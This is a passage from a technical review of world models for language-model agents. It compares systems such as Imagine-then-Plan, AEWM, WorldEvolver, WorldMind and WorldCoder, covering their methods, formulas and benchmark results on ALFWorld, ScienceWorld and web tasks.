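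The prompts may also have discouraged the agents from relying on the simulator, because they describe its output as "predictive, not authoritative", which is wrong for an exact copy. The models date from 2025 or earlier and include none from the Claude or Gemini families. Text agents also wouldn't have to interpret pictures. Most importantly, none of the agents had practised with a simulator. The experiment shows that accurate predictions alone are not enough for a prompted agent. Qian and colleagues conclude that agents need training to use such predictions, and several later systems provide that training.

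### Learning when to plan

In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a language model agent, SR2AM, to decide at each turn whether to plan. When it plans, it writes down the current situation, a proposed action and the state it predicts will follow, and may continue for several steps. The language model serves as its own world model, so no outside simulator checks the predictions.

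Deng and colleagues collected training examples from runs by DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model than the one they trained. Another model marked the turns in each run where a plan was needed, then wrote out the plan with its expected states. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 10,787 of these examples and then with RL. It averaged 71.3% on eleven benchmarks in mathematics, science, data tables and web search. MiroThinker, an agent of the same size, scored 74.2% but wrote about twice as many reasoning tokens (11,295 per task against 5,518).

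RL mostly taught the agent to plan further ahead. The average plan became 22.8% longer, while the share of turns with a plan rose by only 2 percentage points. Even so, only about 15% of turns had a plan of two or more steps.

The predicted states contributed little. Before RL, the agent scored 66.6%, and it still scored 65.2% when Deng and colleagues replaced the sequence of actions and expected states with unstructured text. Without the option to skip planning, it also scored 65.2% and used 11% more tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning on DeepSeek's original reasoning gave 65.3% with fewer tokens than the full method. These scores come from 330 questions with three attempts each, so gaps of about a point could be chance. SR2AM is evidence that a model can learn to regulate its planning, but Deng and colleagues did not measure whether the predictions were right, and they counted reasoning tokens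 rather than wasted actions.

### Choosing how far to look ahead

*Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a closer test of learned lookahead. Its world model is a separate Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on expert runs and the agent's own runs to predict the next text observation. At each step $t$, the agent chooses a horizon $K_t$, the number of steps to imagine. If $K_t$ is 0, it acts at once. Otherwise, for each of $K_t$ steps, the agent writes an action and the world model predicts its result. The agent then reads this imagined sequence before it chooses a real action.

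Expert runs show which action to take but not how far to look ahead. Liu and colleagues therefore try every horizon up to a maximum and label each step with

$$\tilde{K}_t = \arg\max_{k}\,\big[\log p(a_t^* \mid s_t, \hat{\tau}_t^{(k)}) - \lambda_K k\big],$$

where $a_t^*$ is the expert's action, $\hat{\tau}_t^{(k)}$ is the imagined sequence of length $k$, and $p$ is the probability that the initial agent gives to the expert's action. Suppose the log-probability is −1.0 without lookahead, −0.4 after one imagined step and −0.35 after two, and that each imagined step costs 0.1. The scores are −1.0, −0.5 and −0.55, so the label is one step.

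The agent learns to imitate both the expert's actions and these labels. It then practises in the real environment by RL, with the reward

$$r_{t+1} = r_{\text{env}} - \lambda_K K_t - \lambda_{\text{step}}.$$

This gives the agent a reason to avoid needless imagining and needless real steps. In a version without agent training, a prompted agent picks the horizon and reflects on the imagined sequence. The table gives success rates in percent with Qwen3-8B as the agent. Implicit world modelling (IWM) trains the agent itself to predict outcomes, without a separate world model.

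| Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld seen | ScienceWorld unseen | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 19.29 | 9.79 | 8.61 | 18.62 |
| Imagine-then-Plan, prompted agent | 41.43 | 20.61 | 19.86 | 25.25 |
| Expert fine-tuning | 70.71 | 56.70 | 49.67 | 52.30 |
| WKM | 79.29 | 60.31 | 47.68 | 61.15 |
| IWM | 82.14 | 59.27 | 54.30 | 57.30 |
| Imagine-then-Plan, trained agent | 88.57 | 61.85 | 56.95 | 68.10 |

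The prompted agent more than doubled ReAct's success in ALFWorld, so a prompted agent can benefit from a world model, at least in a text environment and from a weak starting point. But the gain was narrow, since 27 of the 31 extra tasks it completed involved finding one or two objects and putting them somewhere. On tasks that also involve cleaning, heating or cooling an object, it completed only two more than ReAct.

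The trained agent needed RL to clearly outperform expert fine-tuning. Without RL, it succeeded on 71.42% of ALFWorld tasks, one task more than with expert fine-tuning alone. Learning from labelled lookahead was therefore not enough, which fits Qian and colleagues' view that agents need practice to use a simulator. But fine-tuning, WKM and IWM had no comparable RL stage, so the table doesn't isolate how much lookahead contributed to the final score. RL without any world model has reached similar scores on ALFWorld.

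The comparison between horizons is cleaner. With a fixed horizon, success peaked at three steps and then fell as the predicted facts became less accurate. Choosing the horizon at each step gave higher success with fewer tokens, and it also did better than choosing the horizon at random. Liu and colleagues report success rates and token use but not invalid or repeated actions. WorldEvolver handles unreliable predictions differently, by withholding those in which its world model has low confidence.

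### Learning the form without the skill

An agent can also learn to write convincing predictions without getting better at predicting. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues call this the format-capability gap in *Internalizing the Future* (2026). They fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model to write a forecast of its next steps and state its confidence as a percentage before each action. On seven sets of questions that require a search engine, it averaged 37.4%, compared with 38.2% for a model fine-tuned without forecasts.

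To fix this, Zhang and colleagues teach prediction earlier, during mid-training, a stage between general training and fine-tuning. They started with 200 billion tokens of recorded agent runs. They then had a language model read how some of these runs continued and insert forecasts at earlier points, worded to avoid giving away the answer. After this stage, fine-tuning with forecasts gave 41.8%, compared with 39.9% without them.

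The last stage is RL with extra rewards for good forecasts. One reward depends on whether keywords from the forecast turn up later in the run. Another depends on the stated confidence $q$:

$$R_{\text{calib}} = I - (q - I)^2,$$

where $I$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An agent that is 90% confident gets 0.99 when it succeeds and −0.81 when it fails. If it had been only 20% confident in the failed run, it would have lost just 0.04. This addresses a weakness of Qian and colleagues' agents, which had no training in how far to trust a forecast. The confidence also feeds into the reward for the action itself.

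The finished model averaged 50.6% on the search questions, compared with 46.1% for ordinary fine-tuning plus RL and 48.4% for IWM plus RL. On competition mathematics, the gain over ordinary fine-tuning plus RL was smaller, from 28.0% to 29.5%. Mid-training on forecasts didn't help by itself, since a model given it before ordinary fine-tuning plus RL averaged only 45.2% on search.

The keyword reward looks easy to satisfy. In one training example, the question is when a co-founder of the clown theatre Litsedei was born, and the keywords are "information, retrieval, co-founder, Litsedei, theatre". Most of these would appear in almost any attempt. The results may therefore come more from planning and calibrated confidence than from predicting what a search returns. Zhang and colleagues did not test household tasks or websites, where predictions of the next state would be easier to check.

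### Correcting the step instead of predicting its result

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Editing World Model*, question whether an agent needs predicted observations at all. Search results and terminal output are hard to predict, and the agent can often get the real ones by running the search or command. In their analysis, the problem is often the agent's interpretation. It treats a guess as a fact or partial progress as success, and the mistake stays in its history and misleads later steps.

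The AEWM model reads the history and the agent's proposed reasoning and action before the action runs. It labels the proposal critical if the solution needs it, exploratory if it reduces uncertainty, and noisy if it is unlikely to help. The exploratory label matters because a search that finds nothing can still be reasonable. If the proposal is noisy, AEWM replaces both the reasoning and the action, and the new action runs in the real environment.

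AEWM learned the labels from successful runs that another model had annotated knowing how they ended. It learned rewriting from examples in which a stronger model's replacement led to real progress. On 3,000 held-out decisions, it scored 70.5 on macro-F1, which weights the three labels equally, compared with 59.9 for the best general-purpose model.

Sun and colleagues tested AEWM with three agents on six benchmarks for web research, terminal work and software engineering. The average score rose from 28.5 to 41.8 for the agent with 4 billion parameters, from 34.5 to 44.1 for the one with 9 billion and from 42.2 to 48.8 for the one with 35 billion. AEWM has 35 billion parameters, so the smaller agents also benefited from having a larger model write some of their actions. With Qwen3.5-Plus, the strongest agent they tried, the score on the research benchmark BrowseComp rose from 44.1% to 52.7%,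 but gains in terminal work and software engineering were limited.

On BrowseComp, the 35-billion-parameter agent scored 40.9% alone and 48.1% with AEWM. When AEWM only gave hints and the agent wrote its own revision, the score was 41.8%. With direct replacement, the agent doesn't have to interpret advice and decide how to use it, which is where Qian and colleagues' agents failed. Part of the gain comes from which steps AEWM rewrites, since rewriting the same share of steps, chosen at random, gave 44.1%. Prompting DeepSeek-V4-Pro to fill AEWM's role gave 47.4%.

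Sun and colleagues call AEWM a world model, but it is closer to the judge that Tang and colleagues trained for phone tasks. It does not predict what the environment will do next.

Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned the 35-billion-parameter agent on successful runs that AEWM had corrected, then tested it without AEWM. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on the agent's own successful runs.

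| Agent | BrowseComp score | BrowseComp turns | Terminal-Bench 2.0 score | Terminal-Bench 2.0 turns | Doc2Repo score | Doc2Repo turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.9 | 56.2 | 37.1 | 83.1 | 42.8 | 78.1 |
| Trained on its own runs | 43.2 | 44.0 | 40.8 | 73.6 | 46.1 | 76.3 |
| Trained on corrected runs | 45.4 | 39.3 | 43.4 | 69.2 | 48.6 | 89.8 |

On BrowseComp, the agent trained on corrected runs needed 17 fewer turns than the original, a 30% reduction. Training on the agent's own successes, without AEWM, had already removed 12 of those turns. On Doc2Repo, where the agent builds a software repository from its documentation, training on corrected runs made the agent take more turns and score higher.

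## WorldEvolver: a world model that learns during use

The trained world models described so far stop learning when their training ends, even though every real action an agent takes shows whether the last prediction was right. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes WorldEvolver, a system that learns from these results during use. It stores what it learns as text in a memory, which a prompted language model reads before making a prediction, and it never changes a model's weights.

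### One step with WorldEvolver

In the planning tests, one language model serves as both agent and world model. The agent drafts an action. The program then searches the memory for the five past actions most similar to the draft and puts each one into the world model's prompt, with the observations before and after it. The world model predicts what the drafted action would do. The program shows the agent this prediction only if the world model's confidence is high enough. Either way, the agent then chooses again, and the program executes the final choice and stores the result.

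Similarity depends only on the words in the two actions. If $A$ and $B$ are their sets of words, the score is $|A \cap B| / |A \cup B|$. For example, "take soapbottle 2 from garbagecan 1" and "take soapbottle 1 from shelf 1" share four of their seven distinct words, so they score 0.57.

That pair comes from a failure in ALFWorld. The stored action had picked up a bottle, so the world model predicted that the new one would too, but the game returned "Nothing happens". The new action may have failed because the agent was still holding the first bottle, since ALFWorld lets it hold only one object at a time. A search that compares only actions misses such differences.

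The memory also contains rules. After each action, the language model breaks the predicted and real observations into facts, such as "fridge 1 is open", and the program compares the two sets. If they differ, the language model may write a general rule about what the action leaves unchanged, such as "Examining an object does not move it." Each rule starts with a score of 1, which rises or falls as later observations support or contradict it. Rules that drop to zero or below no longer appear in the prompt.

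If the agent switches to a different action after seeing a prediction, the world model predicts again for the new action, so that the program compares the real result with a prediction for the action the agent took.

### Confidence in a prediction

The confidence score is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the world model gave to the $n$ tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_n$ of its prediction:

$$q = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, \ldots)\right).$$

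The agent sees the prediction only if $q$ reaches a threshold, which Zhang and colleagues set between 0.999 and 0.999999 depending on the model and environment. At a threshold of 0.99999, a 20-token prediction passes only if the model gave the whole text a probability of at least 0.9998.

Such strict thresholds are necessary because the model is overconfident. On ALFWorld, its average confidence was 0.99, while the average word overlap between predicted and real observations was 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Confidence is more useful for ranking predictions. The more confident of two predictions was the more accurate one 66% of the time on ALFWorld and 70% on ScienceWorld, compared with 50% for guessing.

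### Prediction accuracy

The prediction test uses 195 recorded trajectories per environment from the *From Word to World* data. The memory starts empty and grows as the model works through the trajectories. The table shows the percentage of observations predicted exactly. RAWM is a simplified version of an earlier method that retrieves one similar transition from a fixed library. The Imagine-then-Plan baseline is a prompted version without the training used in the original Imagine-then-Plan method.

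| Method | ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld, Gemma-4-31B | ScienceWorld, Gemma-4-26B | ScienceWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | ScienceWorld, Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 3.6 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 7.6 |
| RAWM | 20.1 | 14.4 | 34.3 | 14.9 | 2.8 | 32.8 |
| Imagine-then-Plan | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| WorldEvolver, rules only | 7.5 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 13.3 |
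| WorldEvolver, transitions only | 47.2 | 34.9 | 56.3 | 34.7 | 28.9 | 56.7 |
| WorldEvolver, both | 52.9 | 37.0 | 56.4 | 51.6 | 29.8 | 62.0 |

Stored transitions account for most of the improvement. The rules make a large difference only for Gemma-4-26B on ScienceWorld. Retrieving one transition instead of five lowered Gemma-4-26B's score to 40.1% on ALFWorld and to 15.9% on ScienceWorld, where it was barely ahead of RAWM.

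Zhang and colleagues erased the memory before each trajectory to see how much the model learned from earlier tasks. Gemma-4-26B's accuracy fell from 51.6% to 20.7% on ScienceWorld but only from 52.9% to 43.9% on ALFWorld, so most of the useful transitions in ALFWorld came from the same trajectory.

### Planning success

In the planning test, Zhang and colleagues ran two agents, ReAct and ReflAct, on 134 ALFWorld tasks and 90 ScienceWorld tasks. Before each action, ReflAct writes a sentence about its situation relative to the goal. Each agent had five tries per task, with up to 30 steps per try, and a task counted as solved if any try succeeded. The table shows success rates in percent.

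| Environment, model and agent | No world model | RAWM | Imagine-then-Plan | WorldEvolver, all predictions | WorldEvolver, confident predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B, ReAct | 23.88 | 22.39 | 25.37 | 24.63 | 26.12 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B, ReflAct | 26.12 | 20.15 | 23.13 | 24.63 | 27.61 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini, ReAct | 49.25 | 41.79 | 38.81 | 43.28 | 50.75 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini, ReflAct | 50.00 | 42.54 | 30.60 | 44.78 | 47.01 |
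| ScienceWorld, Gemma-4-26B, ReAct | 44.44 | 43.33 | 34.44 | 46.67 | 52.22 |
| ScienceWorld, Gemma-4-26B, ReflAct | 42.22 | 41.11 | 37.78 | 48.89 | 50.00 |
| ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4-mini, ReAct | 65.56 | 57.78 | 60.00 | 62.22 | 63.33 |
| ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4-mini, ReflAct | 60.00 | 58.89 | 58.89 | 62.22 | 63.33 |

The other world models usually lowered the agent's success rate, RAWM in all eight rows and Imagine-then-Plan in seven. WorldEvolver also lowered it in four rows when the agent saw every prediction. With Gemma and ReflAct on ALFWorld, the success rate was 26.12% without a world model, 24.63% when the agent saw every prediction, and 27.61% when the program withheld uncertain ones. With this filter, WorldEvolver beat the agent without a world model in six of the eight rows.

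The large rise in prediction accuracy therefore brought only a small rise in success. One reason is that a prediction helps only if it changes what the agent does. With Gemma, the agent changed its drafted action on 5% to 17% of the steps where it saw a prediction. Qian and colleagues also found that an agent may misuse a correct prediction, even when it comes from a perfect simulator.

Zhang and colleagues also report the share of actions that the environment accepted as valid, which is a more direct measure of blind trial and error. In ALFWorld, the unfiltered version of WorldEvolver raised this share for both models and both agents, for example from 72% to 80% with Gemma and ReAct. In ScienceWorld, the share rose by at most 2 percentage points with GPT-5.4-mini and fell with Gemma. With GPT-5.4-mini on ALFWorld, unfiltered predictions lowered the success rate even though they reduced invalid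 actions.

### Gains of two or three points

The ReflAct success rates on ALFWorld correspond to 35, 33 and 37 completed tasks out of 134. A success rate near 26% on that many tasks has a standard error of almost 4 points, so the differences could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals that overlap in all eight rows, but checking for overlap is a conservative test because the agents faced the same tasks.

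Rerunning an agent also changes its score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six agent configurations ten times each on a software engineering benchmark. Single-run success rates varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. WorldEvolver's planning tests also used temperature 0.

WorldEvolver won six of the eight comparisons, but this doesn't establish a real benefit, because it would win at least six about 14% of the time if each were a coin toss. The best evidence for a benefit comes from Gemma on ScienceWorld, where WorldEvolver completed seven more tasks out of 90 with each agent type. With ReAct, it also led by seven tasks on the first try.

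On ALFWorld with Gemma and ReAct, the agent completed fewer tasks on the first try with WorldEvolver (26) than without a world model (30). The four later tries added nine tasks with WorldEvolver and two without it. WorldEvolver's memory carries over between tries, so it may help the agent avoid repeating a failed attempt. A simple note about the failure might do the same.

Learning from other tasks contributed little. When Zhang and colleagues cleared the unfiltered version's memory before each task but kept it between tries at the same task, success fell by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

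### Stricter tests for trusting a prediction

Confidence in the wording of a prediction doesn't show whether a mistake would change the agent's decision. Even a small error can reverse the order of two nearly equal actions. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, therefore compare the predicted benefit with the likely error. The agent departs from its own choice only if

$$S - B - \xi > 0,$$

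where $S$ is the estimated advantage of the world model's suggestion, $B$ is a bound on the world model's error, set from earlier comparisons with known outcomes, and $\xi$ allows for error in estimating $S$. If the suggestion looks 0.3 better but the two error terms add up to 0.4, the agent keeps its own choice and the system collects more evidence about the world model.

On three tool-calling benchmarks, an agent using Llama-3.1-8B averaged 63.5% without a world model and 50.8% when it always followed one. A confidence filter, which withholds uncertain predictions, raised the average to 68.7%, and Dual-Frontier reached 91.6%. With Qwen3-8B, the filter did slightly worse than no world model (72.5% against 74.0%). So filtering limits the damage from a poor world model but may not make it useful.

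Another option is to get the real result when the prediction is doubtful. *MLE-World* (2026) trains a model to predict the output of machine-learning programs and uses a gate to determine when to get real feedback instead.

### WorldMind: rules and workflows

*Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (Ren, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents WorldMind, which also learns from failed predictions without training. The agent writes each action and the result it expects. If the real result contradicts the expectation, a language model writes a rule, such as going to the destination before trying to put an object there. WorldMind also turns successful runs into short general workflows. For each new task, it retrieves the two most relevant entries.

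The tests use two household simulators with camera images, EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat, and 250 tasks in each. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Version | EB-ALFRED, GPT-3.5-turbo | EB-ALFRED, GPT-4.1-mini | EB-Habitat, GPT-3.5-turbo | EB-Habitat, GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 44.4 | 41.2 | 43.6 | 41.6 |
| Rules only | 42.4 | 46.4 | 45.2 | 47.6 |
| Workflows only | 44.8 | 48.8 | 47.2 | 48.4 |
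| Both | 48.0 | 49.2 | 48.8 | 50.8 |

Ren and colleagues say the rules had the larger effect on success, but workflows alone did better than rules alone in every column. Much of the gain may therefore come from remembering what worked rather than from better predictions.

The rules reduced one kind of blind action. With GPT-3.5-turbo on EB-Habitat, failures caused by invalid actions fell from 105 to 67. But failures from running out of time rose from 4 to 30, which means many runs that had ended in an invalid action now lasted longer and still failed.

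WorldMind's results also depend on the order of the tasks, because early tasks fill the memory that later ones use. On one part of EB-ALFRED, scores for partial and full completion ranged from 53.3 to 73.3 across five task orders, a spread larger than any gain in the table.

### Looking up evidence before predicting

WorldEvolver's program selects what the world model reads. Two systems from October 2026 instead make the world model an agent that uses tools to look for evidence. The first is Trace2Env, the simulator that Long and colleagues built around a reference book and a record of the current state. It has no access to the real environment. If the agent using the simulator deletes a file, the state record ensures that a later attempt to read it fails.

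Trace2Env also labels each retrieved record by how far it applies. A record may support the prediction, be uncertain, or show only the wording of the environment's replies. The last label could help in WorldEvolver's soap bottle example, where the earlier pickup showed what a successful response looks like but not that the new pickup would succeed.

A judge model scored the predictions from 0 to 100 in seven environments, including terminals, websites and a shop. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the average rose from 69.5 with a plain prompt to 75.9 with Trace2Env. Adding five similar past transitions to the plain prompt gave 73.8, about two thirds of the gain. As in WorldEvolver, recorded examples helped more than rules, and in the terminal tests, rules without examples gave no improvement. Each terminal prediction took five model calls and cost about $0.19 with Trace2Env, compared with one call and $0.04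 with the plain prompt.

In ScienceWorld, Trace2Env raised the share of simulated runs that succeeded on replay from 45% to 60% across 40 tasks. Long and colleagues did not test whether Trace2Env's predictions help an agent act better.

In the second system, described in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026), the world model can make up to six read-only queries to the live environment before each prediction. To predict the outcome of a refund request, it might read the customer's record, then the policy the record points to, and then an exception named in that policy. It can also run Python code to work out the result.

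Each read can depend on the one before. If each of three records points to one of ten possible next records, a model that chooses each read after seeing the last needs four reads, while one that must choose them all in advance may need close to 1,000. When Li, Inan and colleagues forced GPT-5.4 to choose its six reads in advance, its success rate on the hardest AppWorld tasks, which involve everyday apps, fell from 53.9% to 38.0%.

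The agent uses the simulator to run 16 complete attempts at a task. The model scores them, and the program executes only the best one in the real environment. The table shows success rates in percent with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, pooled over all tasks in each benchmark. The trained simulator is Qwen-AgentWorld. Tau-bench is the predecessor of tau2-bench.

| Method | tau-bench | AppWorld | OfficeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
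| One real attempt | 67.7 | 33.2 | 52.3 |
| Best of 16, prompted simulator | 25.6 | 14.0 | 17.0 |
| Best of 16, trained simulator | 62.8 | 28.5 | 54.0 |
| Best of 16, simulator with live queries | 78.7 | 45.3 | 61.7 |
| Best of 16 real attempts | 81.1 | 81.4 | 69.3 |

Only the simulator with live queries clearly beat a single real attempt on all three benchmarks, and that result depends on the model. With GPT-5.4 on AppWorld, the best of 16 simulated attempts succeeded 65.3% of the time, compared with 72.0% for one real attempt. Combining four predictions for every simulated step raised the simulated attempts' success rate to 77.8%.

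Live queries reveal facts that are missing from the agent's history and that training cannot supply. They work only where the agent can look without changing the environment, as with a customer database. In ALFWorld, an agent has to open the fridge to see inside. The queries are also real interactions, and 16 simulated attempts can require hundreds of them.

### Memory compared with weight training

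A model with a memory can use a new observation at the next step, without a training run that might damage its old abilities. People can read and correct the memory's entries, and other models can use them. For example, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded on 54.2% of EB-Habitat tasks with a memory built by GPT-3.5-turbo and on 50.8% with its own.

Memory has not matched the accuracy that *From Word to World* achieved by training model weights, although those trained models had far more data and had access to the locations of hidden objects.

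A memory also makes every prompt longer. WorldEvolver limits this by retrieving only five transitions, and its longest prompts had about 4,300 tokens. With Gemma-4-26B, a prediction took 1.48 seconds instead of 1.05.

When only a few entries are retrieved, it matters which ones. When WorldMind's memory limit rose from 20 to 30 entries, success on EB-ALFRED fell from 46.8% to 43.2%, below the rate for the agent with no memory. Ren and colleagues found that very similar entries had crowded out more useful ones, and that retrieving three entries instead of two restored the score. False entries did more damage. When they replaced a fifth of the entries with false rules, the partial-credit score on one set of tasks fell from 63.0 to 46.7, below the 55.3 that ReAct scored without any memory.

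The computation spent on memory could instead go towards more real steps. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti et al., 2026) compared three web agents that learn during use with a plain agent that had 15 steps instead of 10 and slightly shortened page text. On WebArena with Gemini 3 Flash, the plain agent succeeded on 44.8% of tasks and used about 74,000 tokens per task. The three learning agents succeeded on 39.3% to 41.0% and used 83,000 to 107,000 tokens. Their memories hold workflows, skills and advice rather than predictions. But WorldEvolver also uses extra computation, calling its world model about twice per step, and it has not been compared with a plain agent given more steps.

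Memory and weight training can also work together. *WALL-E 2.0* (2025) used symbolic rules to correct a language model's predictions without training. *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (2026) combines rules with a fine-tuned model and trains it only on transitions that the rules do not cover. In PlanCraft, a set of Minecraft crafting tasks, training on 100 such transitions gave 86.1% accuracy, close to the full system's 87.7%. In WebShop, lookahead raised the agent's average reward only when it used the rules.

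## WorldCoder: world models written as programs

WorldEvolver stores its rules as text, but a world model can also be a program that a computer runs to make predictions. In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) built an agent in which GPT-4 writes such a program and an ordinary search algorithm plans with it, so the language model never chooses the actions. They also counted real actions, which directly measures one kind of trial and error.

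### Write, check, repair

WorldCoder describes a state as a set of objects, each with a name, a position and properties such as whether a door is locked. The program consists of a transition function $\hat{T}$, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state, and a reward function $\hat{R}$, which returns the reward and whether the task is finished.

The agent starts by taking about ten random actions and recording the results. GPT-4 reads some of these records and writes a program to predict the result of an action. The program is tested on all the records, and if any prediction is wrong, GPT-4 gets the failed cases and repairs the code. Once the program passes, a planner uses it to search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and the agent carries it out. The agent adds each real result to its records, and GPT-4 repairs the program again if a prediction was wrong.

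In Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, GPT-4's program contains a rule that looks like this when condensed:

```python
target = (player.x + dx, player.y + dy)
box = box_at(target)
if wall_at(target):
    return state                  # the player stays put
if box:
    beyond = (box.x + dx, box.y + dy)
    if wall_at(beyond) or box_at(beyond):
        return state              # the box is stuck
    box.x, box.y = beyond
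player.x, player.y = target
```

The rule applies to any box, so the program also works on levels with more boxes than the agent has seen.

### The optimism condition

MiniGrid is a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors, boxes and balls. In one task, the agent has to pick up a box behind a locked door. If only turning left and right had any effect during the agent's first random actions, a program in which turning works and every other action does nothing would fit all the records. But the goal is unreachable under that program, so the planner cannot find a plan and the agent has to keep acting at random.

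WorldCoder therefore looks for a program that meets two conditions. Write $u$ for the goal, $\mathcal{D}$ for the records and $d$ for a signal that is 1 when the task is finished. The first condition is that the program fits the data:

$$\hat{T}(s,a) = s' \ \text{ and } \ \hat{R}(u,s,a,s') = (r,d) \quad \text{for every } (u,s,a,r,s',d) \in \mathcal{D}.$$

The second is optimism. From the initial state $s_0$, there must be some sequence of actions $a_1, \ldots, a_n$ that reaches the goal according to the program:

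$$s_i = \hat{T}(s_{i-1}, a_i) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \ldots, n, \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{R}(u, s_{n-1}, a_n, s_n) = (r, 1) \ \text{ with } r > 0.$$

The search for a program counts optimism only for programs that fit every record in the data. The sequence of actions doesn't have to work in reality. GPT-4 has to guess what untried actions do, and it can use general knowledge, such as that keys open doors.

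The reward function can be a guess too. If the goal is to open a door with a key and the agent has never received a reward, the program might reward touching the key. That guess may be wrong, but it still gets the agent to the key.

### When the optimistic program is wrong

Tang and colleagues print a full run of the locked-door task. After the random actions, GPT-4 guessed that "move forward" moves the agent unless there is a wall ahead. The resulting plan led through the locked door, and the agent didn't move. GPT-4 then repaired the rule, which in condensed form changed like this:

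```python
if not wall_at(front):                                  # before
    agent.position = front

if not wall_at(front) and not locked_door_at(front):    # after
    agent.position = front
```

The repaired program fitted the data, but it again contained no way to get the box. GPT-4 therefore guessed how picking up, dropping and unlocking work. It assumed that the agent must stand on an object to pick it up, so the agent tried to step onto the key and failed. The next guess, that the agent can pick up an object in front of it, was right. The agent then opened the door and tried to pick up the box while still holding the key, which also failed. After one more repair to the program, the agent put the key down first and got the box.

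Each plan tests the hypothesis that the program is correct. Either the plan reaches the goal, or at some step the real result differs from the program's prediction and rules out the program. A random action often does neither, for example when the agent turns in place for the tenth time.

Tang and colleagues use this argument to prove that the agent needs at most $L(K+1)$ actions to reach the goal. Here $L$ is the length of the shortest route between the two states that are furthest apart, and $K$ is the size of the largest set of observations in which each one rules out a program that all the others allow. If $L$ were 20 and $K$ were 4, the limit would be 100.

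The proof assumes a perfect planner, an environment without randomness, and a program search that always meets both conditions. For programs in a language as general as Python, $K$ could be enormous, so the theorem explains why the method can be efficient but doesn't predict how many actions it will take. It also gives no finite limit for Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out, so some states can't be reached from others.

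Optimism is also risky where actions are irreversible. In an online shop, the test of a hypothesis could be a purchase.

### Real actions and language model calls

The table compares WorldCoder with deep RL, meaning RL with a neural network.

| Environment | WorldCoder | Deep RL |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 50 actions to build the world model | More than 1 million steps to learn two-box levels |
| MiniGrid, box behind a locked door | At most 100 actions | No solution after 300 million actions |
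| ALFWorld | About 20 exploratory steps before the first reward | No comparison |

In most of the other MiniGrid tasks, deep RL needed 10,000 to 100,000 steps. These differences are far too large to be chance, but they don't come from the program format alone. GPT-4's training had already covered keys, doors and Sokoban, whereas the deep RL agents started from scratch. In Sokoban, the deep RL agents also received the grid as an image, while WorldCoder received a list of objects.

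ReAct is a fairer comparison because its language model also has prior knowledge of Sokoban. It solved only 15% (± 8 points) of basic levels. But ReAct has no planner, so the experiment doesn't show how much of WorldCoder's advantage comes from the search algorithm. To check that WorldCoder wasn't just recalling the known rules, Tang and colleagues added teleportation gates that stop working when a box blocks them. The agent learned these rules too and used the gates to solve levels faster.

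WorldCoder also needs fewer language model calls in the long run. In Sokoban it used about 400,000 tokens ($15) to write the program, and after that it could act without further calls. A new goal in the same environment takes at most about one call, to update the reward function. ReAct makes a call for every action. If each call used 2,000 tokens, ReAct would use as many tokens in 200 actions as WorldCoder used to write the program.

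The optimism condition made little difference in Sokoban, where the agent gets a reward for each box on a target and random actions soon earn some. It mattered much more where rewards are rare. Without the condition, WorldCoder failed in the harder MiniGrid tasks unless it could start from a program written for an easier task, and it never earned any reward in ALFWorld.

The ALFWorld result is less impressive than it looks when compared with the other ALFWorld experiments, because Tang and colleagues converted the game into a fully observed problem. The state lists the objects and their locations, so the agent didn't have to search for hidden objects. It did have to learn that it can't take something out of a closed container or pick up a second object while holding one, and its program grew to more than 250 lines.

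### Hidden objects, chance and search results

Hidden state and randomness both make WorldCoder's first condition impossible to meet. If opening a drawer from the same visible state reveals an apple one time and nothing the next, no deterministic program can fit both records, however often GPT-4 repairs it. Tang and colleagues suggest handling randomness with programs that output probabilities.

On a website, a few lines of code can express that clicking "Add to Cart" puts a product in the cart, but not which products a search returns. In their survey, Li and colleagues describe AutoWebWorld, which models web environments as finite-state machines (fixed sets of states with rules for moving between them). This approach suits a site whose pages are known in advance better than one with a large, changing catalogue.

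In *PatchWorld*, Bai, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested programs on seven text environments, several of which have hidden state. Each program keeps an estimate of the environment's state, predicts the next observation and corrects the estimate when the real observation arrives. A language model writes and repairs the program from recorded runs. At each step, the agent sees the predicted results of up to eight actions and chooses one of the actions. The table shows success rates in percent.

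| World model | ALFWorld | WebShop | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ReAct) | 17.5 | 56.0 | 74.4 |
| Prompted language model | 14.5 | 46.0 | 75.7 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 9.6 | 22.6 | 63.5 |
| WorldCoder program | 3.5 | 43.0 | 64.4 |
| PatchWorld program | 6.0 | 58.5 | 76.4 |

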